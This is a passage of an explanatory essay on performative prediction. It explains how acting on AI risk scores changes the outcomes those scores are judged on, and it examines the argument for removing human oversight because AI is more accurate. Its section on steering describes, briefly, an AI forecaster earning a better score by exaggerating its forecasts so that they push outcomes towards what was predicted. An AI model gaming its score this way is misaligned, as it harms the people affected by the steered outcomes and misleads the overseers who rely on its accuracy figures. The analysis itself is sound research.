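# How AI decisions change the outcomes they are scored on, and what this means for removing human oversight

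## How automated decisions are scored, and the argument from accuracy to automation

Hospitals, banks and courts make many decisions about people with the help of predictive systems, software that estimates how likely an event is, such as a death, a missed loan payment or a new arrest. An institution usually picks a system because it predicted past outcomes well. But when staff act on the predictions, they can change the outcomes, and therefore the records used to check the system. Researchers call it performativity when a prediction, or a decision based on it, affects the outcome predicted. Performativity bears on the popular argument that people should stop overseeing AI systems wherever the AI is more accurate than they are.

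The managers of a hypothetical hospital want to know which ward patients are likely to deteriorate, meaning that they will need intensive care. A supplier runs its model on the hospital's records of 1,000 patients from last year, of whom 100 deteriorated. The model puts 200 patients in a high-risk group, each with a 40% chance of deteriorating, and gives the other 800 a 2.5% chance. In the records, 80 of the high-risk patients and 20 of the others deteriorated, which matches both predictions exactly, so the managers buy the model.

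Now a new patient arrives, and the model estimates a 40% chance that she will deteriorate (the prediction). A nurse moves her to a bed with closer monitoring (the decision). She then deteriorates or doesn't (the outcome), and somebody enters the result in her file (the record). At the end of the year, an analyst compares a thousand such files with the model's predictions and calculates a score. In last year's test, the model made its predictions after the outcomes had occurred, so nobody moved a patient because of them.

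The hospital can measure three things, and people tend to call all of them "accuracy". Backtest accuracy is how well a system predicts outcomes that occurred before anyone used it. Post-deployment accuracy is how well its predictions match the outcomes that staff record while it is in use. Decision value is how much better or worse outcomes are because the institution uses the system, compared with a stated alternative, which here is the hospital without the model. We assume that next year's patients are exactly like last year's, and we count a high-risk label as a prediction that the patient will deteriorate.

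| What staff do with the high-risk group | Deteriorations among the 200 | Deteriorations among the 800 | Correct predictions | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (same as the backtest) | 80 | 20 | 86% | none |
| Closer monitoring, which prevents half | 40 | 20 | 82% | 40 fewer deteriorations |
| Less treatment, which adds half again | 120 | 20 | 90% | 40 more deteriorations |

Closer monitoring helps the patients but lowers the model's accuracy score, because 40 of its correct warnings now count as false alarms. If doctors instead take a high predicted risk as a sign that treatment is futile and withhold it, more patients deteriorate and the accuracy score rises. An analyst who saw only the accuracy scores would choose the harmful model over the helpful one.

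The model's measured benefit also depends on what it is compared with. If experienced nurses using only their own judgement would have prevented 50 deteriorations, the model in the second row prevents 40 more than doing nothing, but 10 fewer than the nurses.

### Calibration and AUC

The share of correct predictions is a poor score for rare events. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, points out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. The invented hospital could have scored 90% last year by labelling nobody. Researchers therefore prefer two other measures.

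A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. The hospital's model was perfectly calibrated in the backtest but loses that calibration under closer monitoring, when only 20% of the patients with a 40% forecast deteriorate (40 of 200).

Discrimination here means the ability to rank cases, not unfair treatment. It is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the backtest, the model put 80% of the patients who deteriorated in the high-risk group, and 13.3% of those who did not. The chance of a correct ranking is 0.8 × 0.867, or 0.69, and the chance of a tie is 0.28, so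 the AUC is 0.69 + 0.14 = 0.83. Closer monitoring lowers the AUC to 0.75, and withholding treatment raises it to 0.88.

A model can have a high AUC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving all the probabilities from a well-calibrated model makes its calibration poor but leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. A model that gives every patient a 10% probability is perfectly calibrated in a hospital where 10% of patients have the predicted outcome, but its AUC is 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six risk tools for pretrial decisions, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Very few validation studies of such tools report calibration.

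### The accuracy argument

Written out with its assumptions, the argument for removing human oversight on grounds of accuracy goes like this:

1. AI alone predicts past cases better than humans do.
2. Human intervention in the AI's decisions lowers accuracy.
3. Accuracy on past cases carries over to general use.
4. Accuracy is what matters in choosing who decides.
5. So human oversight should go.

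It is easier to find people who hold parts of this argument than people who defend all of it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton came close in 2016 when he said "We should stop training radiologists now". *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) opens with that quotation but reaches a narrower conclusion, that unless doctors learn to use AI advice better, each case should go either to the AI or to a doctor, and rarely to a doctor with AI help. In the business press, Kahn (2025) wrote in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* that AI on its own often produces the best results and that momentum towards automation is building, though he added that a lot depends on how people and AI work together. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in BMJ Digital Health & AI, starts from the finding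 that AI alone can beat doctors who have access to the same AI, but it warns that such studies do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical work and calls for trials in live clinics.

Human oversight takes two main forms. In one, a person reviews individual cases and can overturn the system's decision. In the other, people monitor the system as a whole and can change or stop it. The experiments on human intervention almost all concern the review of individual cases, so even a clear result from them does not apply to monitoring.

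### Does AI alone predict better?

The American psychologist Paul Meehl argued in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* that formulas predict better than experts. The book reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians with simple statistical rules, and the rules did as well or better in nearly all of them.

In medicine, current language models can score well above physicians on written cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares physicians with several AI systems on about 150 primary-care cases. On a 0–100 scale for the choice of diagnostic tests, Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 and the physicians 66.9. For initial treatment, Opus scored 86.6 and the physicians 61.2. About 21% of the physicians' cases were rated poor or very poor, against about 5% of Opus's. The lead varies by model, and Google's Gemini scored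 62.9 on treatment, only 1.7 points above the physicians.

The evidence from courts is much more mixed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a signature or demand cash bail. In a random subset of 1,891 cases, the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. Seeing it made no difference to the judge's error rate. The trial had no arm that used the score alone, so the researchers calculated upper and lower bounds on how well that would have worked. The score alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it would have led to cash bail for people who would not have offended. A language model in the judge's place also did worse, but the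 model dates from 2024 or earlier, so this is weak evidence about today's models. Other work, including a well-known simulation of bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, favours algorithms over judges.

The first premise, then, is well supported for diagnosis from written cases and open to dispute for bail. It needs checking task by task.

### Does human intervention lower accuracy?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. More important for the accuracy argument, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone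 was better than the human, but beat both by 0.46 when the human was better.

In one experiment in Vaccaro and colleagues' sample, people with the AI's help did worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews, but better at classifying birds. On the reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. On the birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at knowing when to trust the AI.

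Newer AI has not changed the pattern. An update on generative AI by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. Humans working with AI beat humans alone by 0.53 but trailed whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the effects come from experiments that tested the AI alone, and leaving out the outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, with small checks by the researchers.

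The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gives the best account of why AI assistance can fail to improve people's decisions. They hired 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and the X-ray with both. The AI, which saw only the X-ray, had an AUC of 0.85 and beat 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining its estimate with a radiologist's would have raised the AUC to 0.88, so the radiologists knew things that the AI did not. Yet on average, the radiologists improved when they were given the clinical history but not when they were given the AI's probabilities.

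The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and less accurate when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight and treated them as independent of their own, though both came largely from the same image. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, that he found something similar among fact-checkers, who sometimes overrode an AI that was 95% confident. The main cause in that case was the fact-checkers' overconfidence.

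Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a mathematical model around the second of the radiologists' mistakes. Somebody has to estimate an unknown quantity and loses the square of the error. The human and the AI each see some of the available clues. Write τ₀ for the precision (one over the variance) of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for that of the human's information and τ_A for that of the AI's. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. A human who takes the AI's estimate for independent evidence counts those clues twice. The expected losses are:

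- human alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- human with AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

When τ₀ and τ_H are 1, λ is one half and the AI is slightly better than the human (τ_A = 1.2), the loss is 0.500 for the human alone, 0.455 for the AI alone and 0.430 for the human with AI, so the human with AI does best. At τ_A = 1.8 the losses are 0.500, 0.357 and 0.388, and the AI alone does best. The switch comes at a τ_A of about 1.41. Some such threshold exists whenever the clues overlap, which is why Amin and colleagues call automation "inevitable" as AI improves. But the result depends on people never learning to allow for the overlap. A human who allowed for it correctly would have a loss of 0.355 at τ_A = 1.8, slightly better than the AI alone, and in this model removing such a person never improves accuracy.

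*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that bail judges in an American city who could overrule a risk score also did worse than the algorithm on average. According to a 2024 summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones. Misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant facts that the score left out, such as drug problems.

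This result seems to contradict the Dane County trial because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. An algorithm can rank people well and still make bad recommendations if someone sets its cut-off in the wrong place.

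Accuracy also depends on how people take part. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements. When the AI was right and a person had first thought otherwise, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. Accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher than with AI advice when a person and the AI judged separately and a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled any disagreement. Where the AI alone had beaten advised humans, this procedure narrowed the gap. In simulations on more than 2,100 written medical cases, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that mixed doctors with AI models were the most accurate. The second premise therefore holds best when a weaker human judge gets advice from a stronger AI and makes the final decision,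 which is also the arrangement most institutions use.

### From past cases to general use

Even if both premises hold for some task, the argument still assumes that accuracy on past cases carries over to general use, which is the premise at issue here. This premise can fail because next year's patients differ from last year's, regardless of who treats them. It can also fail as it did in the invented hospital, where the patients were the same but using the model changed what happened to them.

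Most of the experiments above could not have detected that second kind of failure, because they used tasks with a fixed answer. A hotel review is fake or genuine whatever anyone decides about it. The radiologists read old X-rays, and their readings, which did not affect any patient's treatment, counted as correct if they matched the averaged opinion of five specialists. Agarwal and colleagues had good reason to use specialists' opinions as the standard, since many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, whether a patient gets it depends on what the radiologist recommended. In the algebra of Amin and colleagues, too, no decision can change the unknown quantity.

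Bail is different because a judge who detains someone may prevent the offence that the score predicted, and then nobody finds out whether it would have happened. Both bail studies used chance to address this problem. In Dane County, chance decided whether the judge saw the score, and in the other city it decided which judge heard the case. A lender or hospital that tests a model on its own past records usually has no such random variation to use.

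## The theory of predictions that change what they predict

The invented hospital's model scored worse once nurses acted on its warnings. Economists were arguing about this kind of effect long before anyone made predictions by computer. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that public economic forecasts defeat themselves. If a respected institute forecasts a high wheat price for next autumn, for example, farmers plant more wheat and the price comes out lower. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey of the field, *Performative Prediction*, Morgenstern did not expect better statistics to help, because he thought that social events, unlike the movements of planets, can change in response to a forecast.

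In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, which he called the self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a rumour that a sound bank will fail can make depositors withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made an argument now known as the Lucas critique: relationships estimated from past data can break down when a government bases policy on them, because people change their expectations.

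### When a public forecast can come true

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in a 1954 paper on prices, and Herbert Simon did so the same year in a paper on election polls. They asked whether a forecaster can allow for people's reactions in advance and publish a prediction that still comes true.

Suppose a pollster privately expects a candidate to win 60% of the vote. If he publishes 60%, some of her supporters become complacent and stay home, and she gets 56%. If he publishes 56%, fewer stay home, and she gets 57%. So 60% is too high and 56% is too low, and some number in between should be exactly right.

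The 1954 papers proved that such a number exists under the mild condition that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, without jumps. Suppose the forecast and the outcome are both on a scale from 0 to 1, and R is the function that gives the outcome for each published forecast. The pollster needs a number y for which y = R(y). On a graph of R, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, a forecast comes true wherever the curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve starts at or above the diagonal because no outcome is below 0, and it ends at or below the diagonal because no outcome is above 1. Since the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, proves the same for forecasts of several quantities at once.

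The condition is that R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The condition fails if, for example, lenders turn away everyone whose forecast risk is above 50%.

Knowing that a correct public forecast exists is much less useful than knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster would have to know R, and therefore how much people will believe the forecast. A pollster trusted by half the voters would need to publish a different number from one trusted by all of them. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

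Palacio-Vera's own model also shows that a correct forecast need not be evidence of foresight. The model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do (such as drivers avoiding a busy road), and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do (such as depositors in a bank run). When everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even if no correct private forecast was possible, because the public forecast determines what people do.

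### A forecast of loan defaults

A small example shows how a forecast can be correct and still do harm. An agency publishes one number, p, the share of a town's borrowers that it expects to default on their loans. Lenders charge more interest when p is higher, and the extra interest pushes more borrowers into default. The default rate is

q = 0.2 + 0.6p

Publishing nothing has the same effect as p = 0, so 20% of borrowers default. The line meets the diagonal at p = 0.5, so if the agency forecasts that 50% of borrowers will default, 50% do, and the forecast is exactly right. But 30 more borrowers in every hundred default than if the agency had published nothing.

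The agency does not know the formula. It has records from before it published anything, and it looks for the forecast with the lowest average squared error on them. Each borrower counts as 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, and the average squared error is

q(1 − q) + (q − p)²

The term q(1 − q) is the error that remains when the forecast matches the default rate, and it is largest when q is one half. The other term is the penalty for getting the rate wrong. On the old records q is 0.2, so the best forecast is 0.2, with an error of 0.16. Once the agency publishes that forecast, the default rate rises to 0.32 and the error to 0.232. The error in use is 45% higher than in the backtest, even though the backtest was correct for the old records.

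### The framework of performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning and founded the field. Textbook theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source that no model can affect. The paper replaces that source with a distribution map, D, where D(θ) is the data that would result from deploying a model with settings θ. In the loan default example, θ is the single number p, and D(p) is a town where a share 0.2 + 0.6p of borrowers default.

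Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average error of model θ on the data that model φ produces. Three definitions follow:

- The performative risk of θ is Risk(θ, D(θ)), its error on its own data.
- θ is performatively stable if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every alternative θ′.
- θ is performatively optimal if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every alternative θ′.

The inequalities for stability and optimality differ only in the last symbol. An institution can check stability by testing every alternative on the data it already has, but to check optimality it must know what data each alternative would have produced, which its records do not show. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the owner of a stable model never finds a reason to change it in the data it produces.

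The framework is broader than the theory of 1954. It covers models that make a separate prediction for each person, whereas the older work considered one central forecast. It allows deployment to change both the outcome and the information used to predict it, as when loan applicants alter their finances to get a better score. It does not assume that a perfect private forecast is possible.

### Learning and steering

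A model can have a low performative risk for two reasons, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate with a simple identity. Let φ be the model that produced the current data. Then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the bracket is the error of the new model on current data. Reducing it is learning in the ordinary sense. The bracket is the change in error that comes from the new model's effect on the data. Reducing that is steering. In the default example, with the old records as the current data, the split looks like this:

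| Forecast | Default rate it leads to | Error on old records | Change once published | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 32% | 0.160 | +0.072 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.800 | −0.600 | 0.200 |

The forecast that every borrower will default is absurd on the old records, where its error is 0.80. But publishing it raises the default rate to 80%, which reduces its error to 0.20. The forecast that won the backtest has a higher error than this when published. The correct forecast, 0.5, has the highest performative risk of any number the agency could publish, because the performative risk of publishing p here is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5.

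Forecasts of 0 and 1 tie for the lowest performative risk, although a forecast of 0 leads to 20% of borrowers defaulting and a forecast of 1 leads to 80%. If lenders reacted slightly more strongly, so that the default rate were 0.2 + 0.65p, forecasting certain default would have a risk of 0.15 and be the only optimal choice. Performative optimality is therefore not evidence that a model does any good, because it measures accuracy, and defaults are easy to predict accurately in a town where nearly everyone defaults.

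An exaggerated forecast can score better than an accurate one even when the forecast has only a mild effect on the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of their numbers, the chance of heads is 0.6 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance of heads is 62.5%. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 66.7%, which makes the chance of heads 63.3%. This forecast scores better because it makes the coin more predictable, which outweighs the small error in the probability.

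This result undermines a standard way of getting honest forecasts. Squared error is a "proper scoring rule", meaning a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A comment on the AI Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that the rule fails when the forecast affects the outcome, because the forecaster gains points both by being accurate and by making the outcome easier to predict.

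One remedy, which Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024) suggest in their conference tutorial *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, is to score outcomes as well as accuracy. If the agency added even a small penalty for each default, a forecast of 0 would score better than a forecast of 1 in the original example. How much any of this matters in practice depends on how much the model's owner can change people's behaviour, which researchers call performative power.

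### Why retraining can settle on the worst forecast

Institutions usually deal with changing data by retraining, which means collecting recent records, fitting a new model and deploying it. The agency sees that 32% of borrowers defaulted, so it publishes 0.32. This forecast raises the default rate to 39.2%, so the agency publishes 0.392, then 0.435, and so on towards 0.5. The gap between forecast and outcome shrinks from 12 percentage points to 7.2 and then 4.3. Yet the squared error rises from 0.232 to 0.244 and then 0.248, because defaults become harder to predict as the rate approaches one half. An analyst who tracked only the gap would miss this increase and report that the forecasts were improving.

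Perdomo and colleagues worked out when retraining settles down at all. Their theorem uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. They measure the shift by the "earth mover's distance", the least amount of probability that one would have to move, times the distance moved, to turn one set of data into the other. In the default example a unit of forecast moves the default rate by 0.6, so ε = 0.6.
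- γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards on either side of the best model. A high γ means that the data pin the best model down firmly.
- β measures how much the slope of the error can change when the data or the model change. A high β means that a small shift in the data pushes hard on the model.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. The agency's ε of 0.6 meets this condition, and each round multiplies its distance from the stable value of 0.5 by 0.6, from 0.3 to 0.18 to 0.108.

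The proof follows a change through one round. If the institution changes its model by an amount d, the data shift by at most εd, which changes the slope of the error curve by at most βεd. Because the curve bends upwards at a rate of at least γ, the best-fitting model moves by at most βεd/γ. If βε/γ is below 1, each correction is smaller than the one before and the sequence of models converges to a point.

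When the condition fails, the corrections may never shrink. Suppose lenders reacted in the opposite way, so that the default rate were 1 − p. Then ε = 1, exactly at the limit. An agency that first published 0.2 would see 80% defaults, publish 0.8, see 20% defaults, and return to 0.2, repeating the cycle forever even though a forecast of 0.5 would have come true. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so no stable model exists and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

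The curvature condition matters as much as the limit on ε. If the error is a linear function of the model's setting, the best setting is always at one end of the range, and even a tiny shift in the data can move it to the other end. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining flips between −1 and 1 however small ε is. They proved that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's assumptions is missing.

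Convergence does not show whether the final model is good. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the error can change per unit change in the data. A small ε therefore keeps the two close. In the default example, however, L is 1, so the limit is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the actual distance is 0.5.

Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic show that, for a broad family of distribution maps, the performative risk is sure to be bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, only if ε is below half the limit, γ/(2β). Between half the limit and the full limit, retraining is most misleading because it still converges but can converge to the model with the highest performative risk. The agency's 0.6 lies in that range. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) also reports that stable models can be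 far from optimal.

The default example is an extreme case because its numbers put the stable forecast exactly where the error is highest. If the default rate were 0.1 + 0.6p, retraining would settle at a forecast of 0.25 with an error of 0.188, which is worse than the 0.10 from forecasting no defaults but better than the 0.30 from forecasting certain default. The problem almost disappears when the forecast has only a weak effect on the outcome. If the default rate were 0.2 + 0.1p, retraining would settle at 0.222 with an error of 0.1728, compared with 0.1719 for the best possible forecast. An institution can therefore safely rely on retraining if it knows that its predictions barely affect the outcome, but it cannot learn from the theory whether that is true.

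To find out, the institution has to deploy more than one model. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic treat the distribution map as a question of cause and effect, which data from a single fixed model cannot answer, however much there is. In the agency's case, a forecast of 0.2 led to 32% defaults and, after one round of retraining, a forecast of 0.32 led to 39.2%. If the relationship is a straight line and nothing else has changed, those two points are enough to work out the whole formula, including its slope of 0.6. Ordinary retraining wastes this information because each round uses only the latest data.

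Something similar happens when developers train an AI forecaster as if its forecasts had no influence on the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson argue in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that such training leads to forecasts that come true once announced. That removes the reward for exaggeration. But in the default example the forecast that comes true is 0.5, so the honest forecaster would get the worst score, and 30 more borrowers per hundred would default than if it had announced no forecast.

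### Calibrated forecasts are always possible

The 1954 proof and the retraining theorem both need outcomes to respond smoothly to forecasts. Many institutions act on thresholds instead. For example, school counsellors may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed level. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, whether or not outcomes respond smoothly, provided that the outcomes stay within known bounds and the predictions do not change the information they are based on.

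The method treats forecasting as a game. In each round the forecaster commits to a forecast, and an opponent then chooses the outcome, perhaps to make the forecast look wrong. Statisticians already had algorithms that stay calibrated over many rounds against any opponent. One of them keeps a tally of past errors, giving more weight to similar cases and similar forecasts, and picks a forecast at which the tally comes to zero. If past forecasts near 0.3 were too low and those near 0.4 too high, it chooses something in between. Perdomo noticed that a population reacting to forecasts can be no harder to forecast than a hostile opponent. He runs the algorithm for n rounds on real responses, keeps the forecasting rule from every round, and picks one of those rules at random for each new case. The remaining calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. With suitable tests, the forecasts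 are calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall.

The random choice is necessary, as an example from Perdomo shows. In it, the chance of the event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast can be correct. But a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number just above it is right on average, because the two errors cancel.

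That is a strong answer to Morgenstern, because it means forecasters can always find public predictions that come true on average, even without knowing R in advance. But the same example shows that this may be worth little. The forecaster who hovers around 50% is calibrated, yet explains none of the variation in outcomes and has a squared error of about 0.25, the highest possible. Forecasting 0 or 1 every time would give an error of 0.01. Perdomo also proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes, predictions calibrated against a set of alternative models are stable against that set, so calibration leads to stable predictions, as retraining does.

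Calibration on live data is one of the main checks an institution can make after it adopts a system. An auditor who checked the agency's forecast of 0.5 would find that exactly half the borrowers had defaulted. The AUC would be only 0.5, but the auditor would naturally conclude that defaults in this town are unpredictable, and nothing in the records would show that the forecast had made them unpredictable.

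### What the theory leaves out

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) points out that the 2020 framework does not cover the case in which nobody deploys a model. The framework can compare one model with another, but it has no term for the effect of having a model rather than none, and decision value often depends on that effect. The default example avoids this problem only by assuming that giving no forecast has the same effect as giving a forecast of 0.

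The basic theory also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it, whatever came before. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes extensions in which the data also depend on the past. In one, this year's data are a mixture of last year's data and the data that the current model would eventually produce. If half of the lenders' remaining reaction occurred each year, the agency's first forecast of 0.2 would be followed by default rates of 26%, 29% and 30.5% on the way to 32%. An evaluation after one year would measure only half of the effect. Retraining still converges in this setting under similar but stricter conditions.

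The basic theory also covers only one deployer. With several, the data depend on all their models, and a model can be stable only in relation to the others. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that when several deployers repeatedly update their models, the process converges under some conditions and becomes chaotic under others. Each deployer may also underestimate the problem. If two agencies each moved the default rate by 0.3 per unit of forecast, each would measure an effect in the safe range, but their combined effect would be 0.6, as in the original example.

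The theory also assumes that the model causes every shift in the data. But a recession could raise defaults from 20% to 32% in the year of the agency's first forecast, and the records would look the same as if the forecast had caused the rise. Some later methods can track changes like this by letting the distribution map itself drift over time, but an institution with one model and one series of records still cannot tell how much of the change it caused.

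Some extensions bring the mathematics closer to current AI. The original theorem assumes that people react to a model's internal settings, which outsiders rarely see. It also assumes that the model's error, plotted against those settings, curves upwards, which is generally false for neural networks. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe versions in which people react only to the model's outputs. The curvature condition then applies to the outputs instead of the settings, and neural networks can meet it much more easily. Other versions drop the condition and guarantee only that retraining ends near a point where small adjustments no longer reduce the error.

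The field mostly lacks real-world measurements. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a full distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world. Doing so would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Borrowers can take years to adapt to a new lending model and years more to repay or default, so even a few rounds of retraining could take decades. Most experiments take a real dataset, such as credit records, and add an invented rule for how people respond. These experiments can confirm that an algorithm behaves as its theorem predicts, but the researchers choose the value of ε themselves. Data are easier to get when a prediction changes only the outcome and not the person's recorded history, as when a hospital treats a patient because of a risk score.

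## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A prediction's effects are easiest to trace in medicine. When a doctor sees a patient's risk score, the patient's age, scans and blood tests are already on record, so acting on the score can change only what happens to the patient afterward.

Doctors respond to a bad prognosis in two opposite ways, and the invented hospital had both. Often they treat the patient more aggressively, for example by prescribing cholesterol-lowering drugs to someone with a high risk of a heart attack, which tends to make the prediction self-defeating. But if a treatment is scarce or hard on the body, they may keep it for people with better prospects, which tends to make the prediction self-fulfilling. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) mentions the Manchester score for small cell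 lung cancer, which is meant partly to stop doctors from overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

### Withholding treatment from patients with a poor prognosis

Van Amsterdam and colleagues start from a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the side effects are severe, the centre decides to limit the therapy to patients likely to live longest. A model trained on the centre's records predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so patients who have them no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours also respond better to radiation, so the centre ends up treating patients who gain nothing from it and turning away those who would benefit.

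Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone got radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survived six months, and the model predicts exactly those rates. Once the centre withdraws treatment from the fast group, only 20 of them survive. Survival across both groups falls from 50% to 40%.

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who were in the group with the better forecast and the share of deaths that were in the group with the worse one. Before the change, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60 of the 100 deaths were in the fast group, so the AUC was 0.60. After the change, 20 more people died. Of the 80 survivors, 60 (75%) had slow-growing tumours, and 80 of the 120 deaths (67%) were in the fast group, so the model was better at predicting who would die, with an AUC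 of 0.71.

An oncologist who knew how fast-growing tumours respond to radiation would have good reason to overrule the policy. If oncologists treated half of the fast group anyway, ten more patients would survive and the AUC would drop to 0.65. An analyst could cite that drop as evidence that human intervention lowers accuracy, even though the intervention saved lives.

### Treating the patients at highest risk

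For the opposite case, suppose a clinic has never given anyone a preventive drug. Of 100 high-risk patients, 40 have a heart attack, and of 100 low-risk patients, 10 do. The clinic adopts a model that separates the two groups correctly and gives the drug to the high-risk group, which halves their heart attack rate. The share of all patients who have a heart attack falls from 25% to 15%.

Before the drug, the high-risk group included 40 of the 50 patients who had heart attacks (80%), and the low-risk group included 90 of the 150 who did not (60%), for an AUC of 0.70. With the drug, those figures are 20 of 30 (67%) and 90 of 170 (53%), and the AUC is 0.60. A clinic that retired any model whose AUC fell below 0.65 would retire this one, and 20 more patients in every 200 would have heart attacks.

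### When a higher AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out in general when the AUC and the patients' outcomes move in opposite directions. Their model has one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast. Doctors treat every patient whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a cut-off. The outcome can be good, such as survival, in which case they treat the patients with the best prospects, or bad, such as a heart attack, in which case they treat those at highest risk. Two definitions follow:

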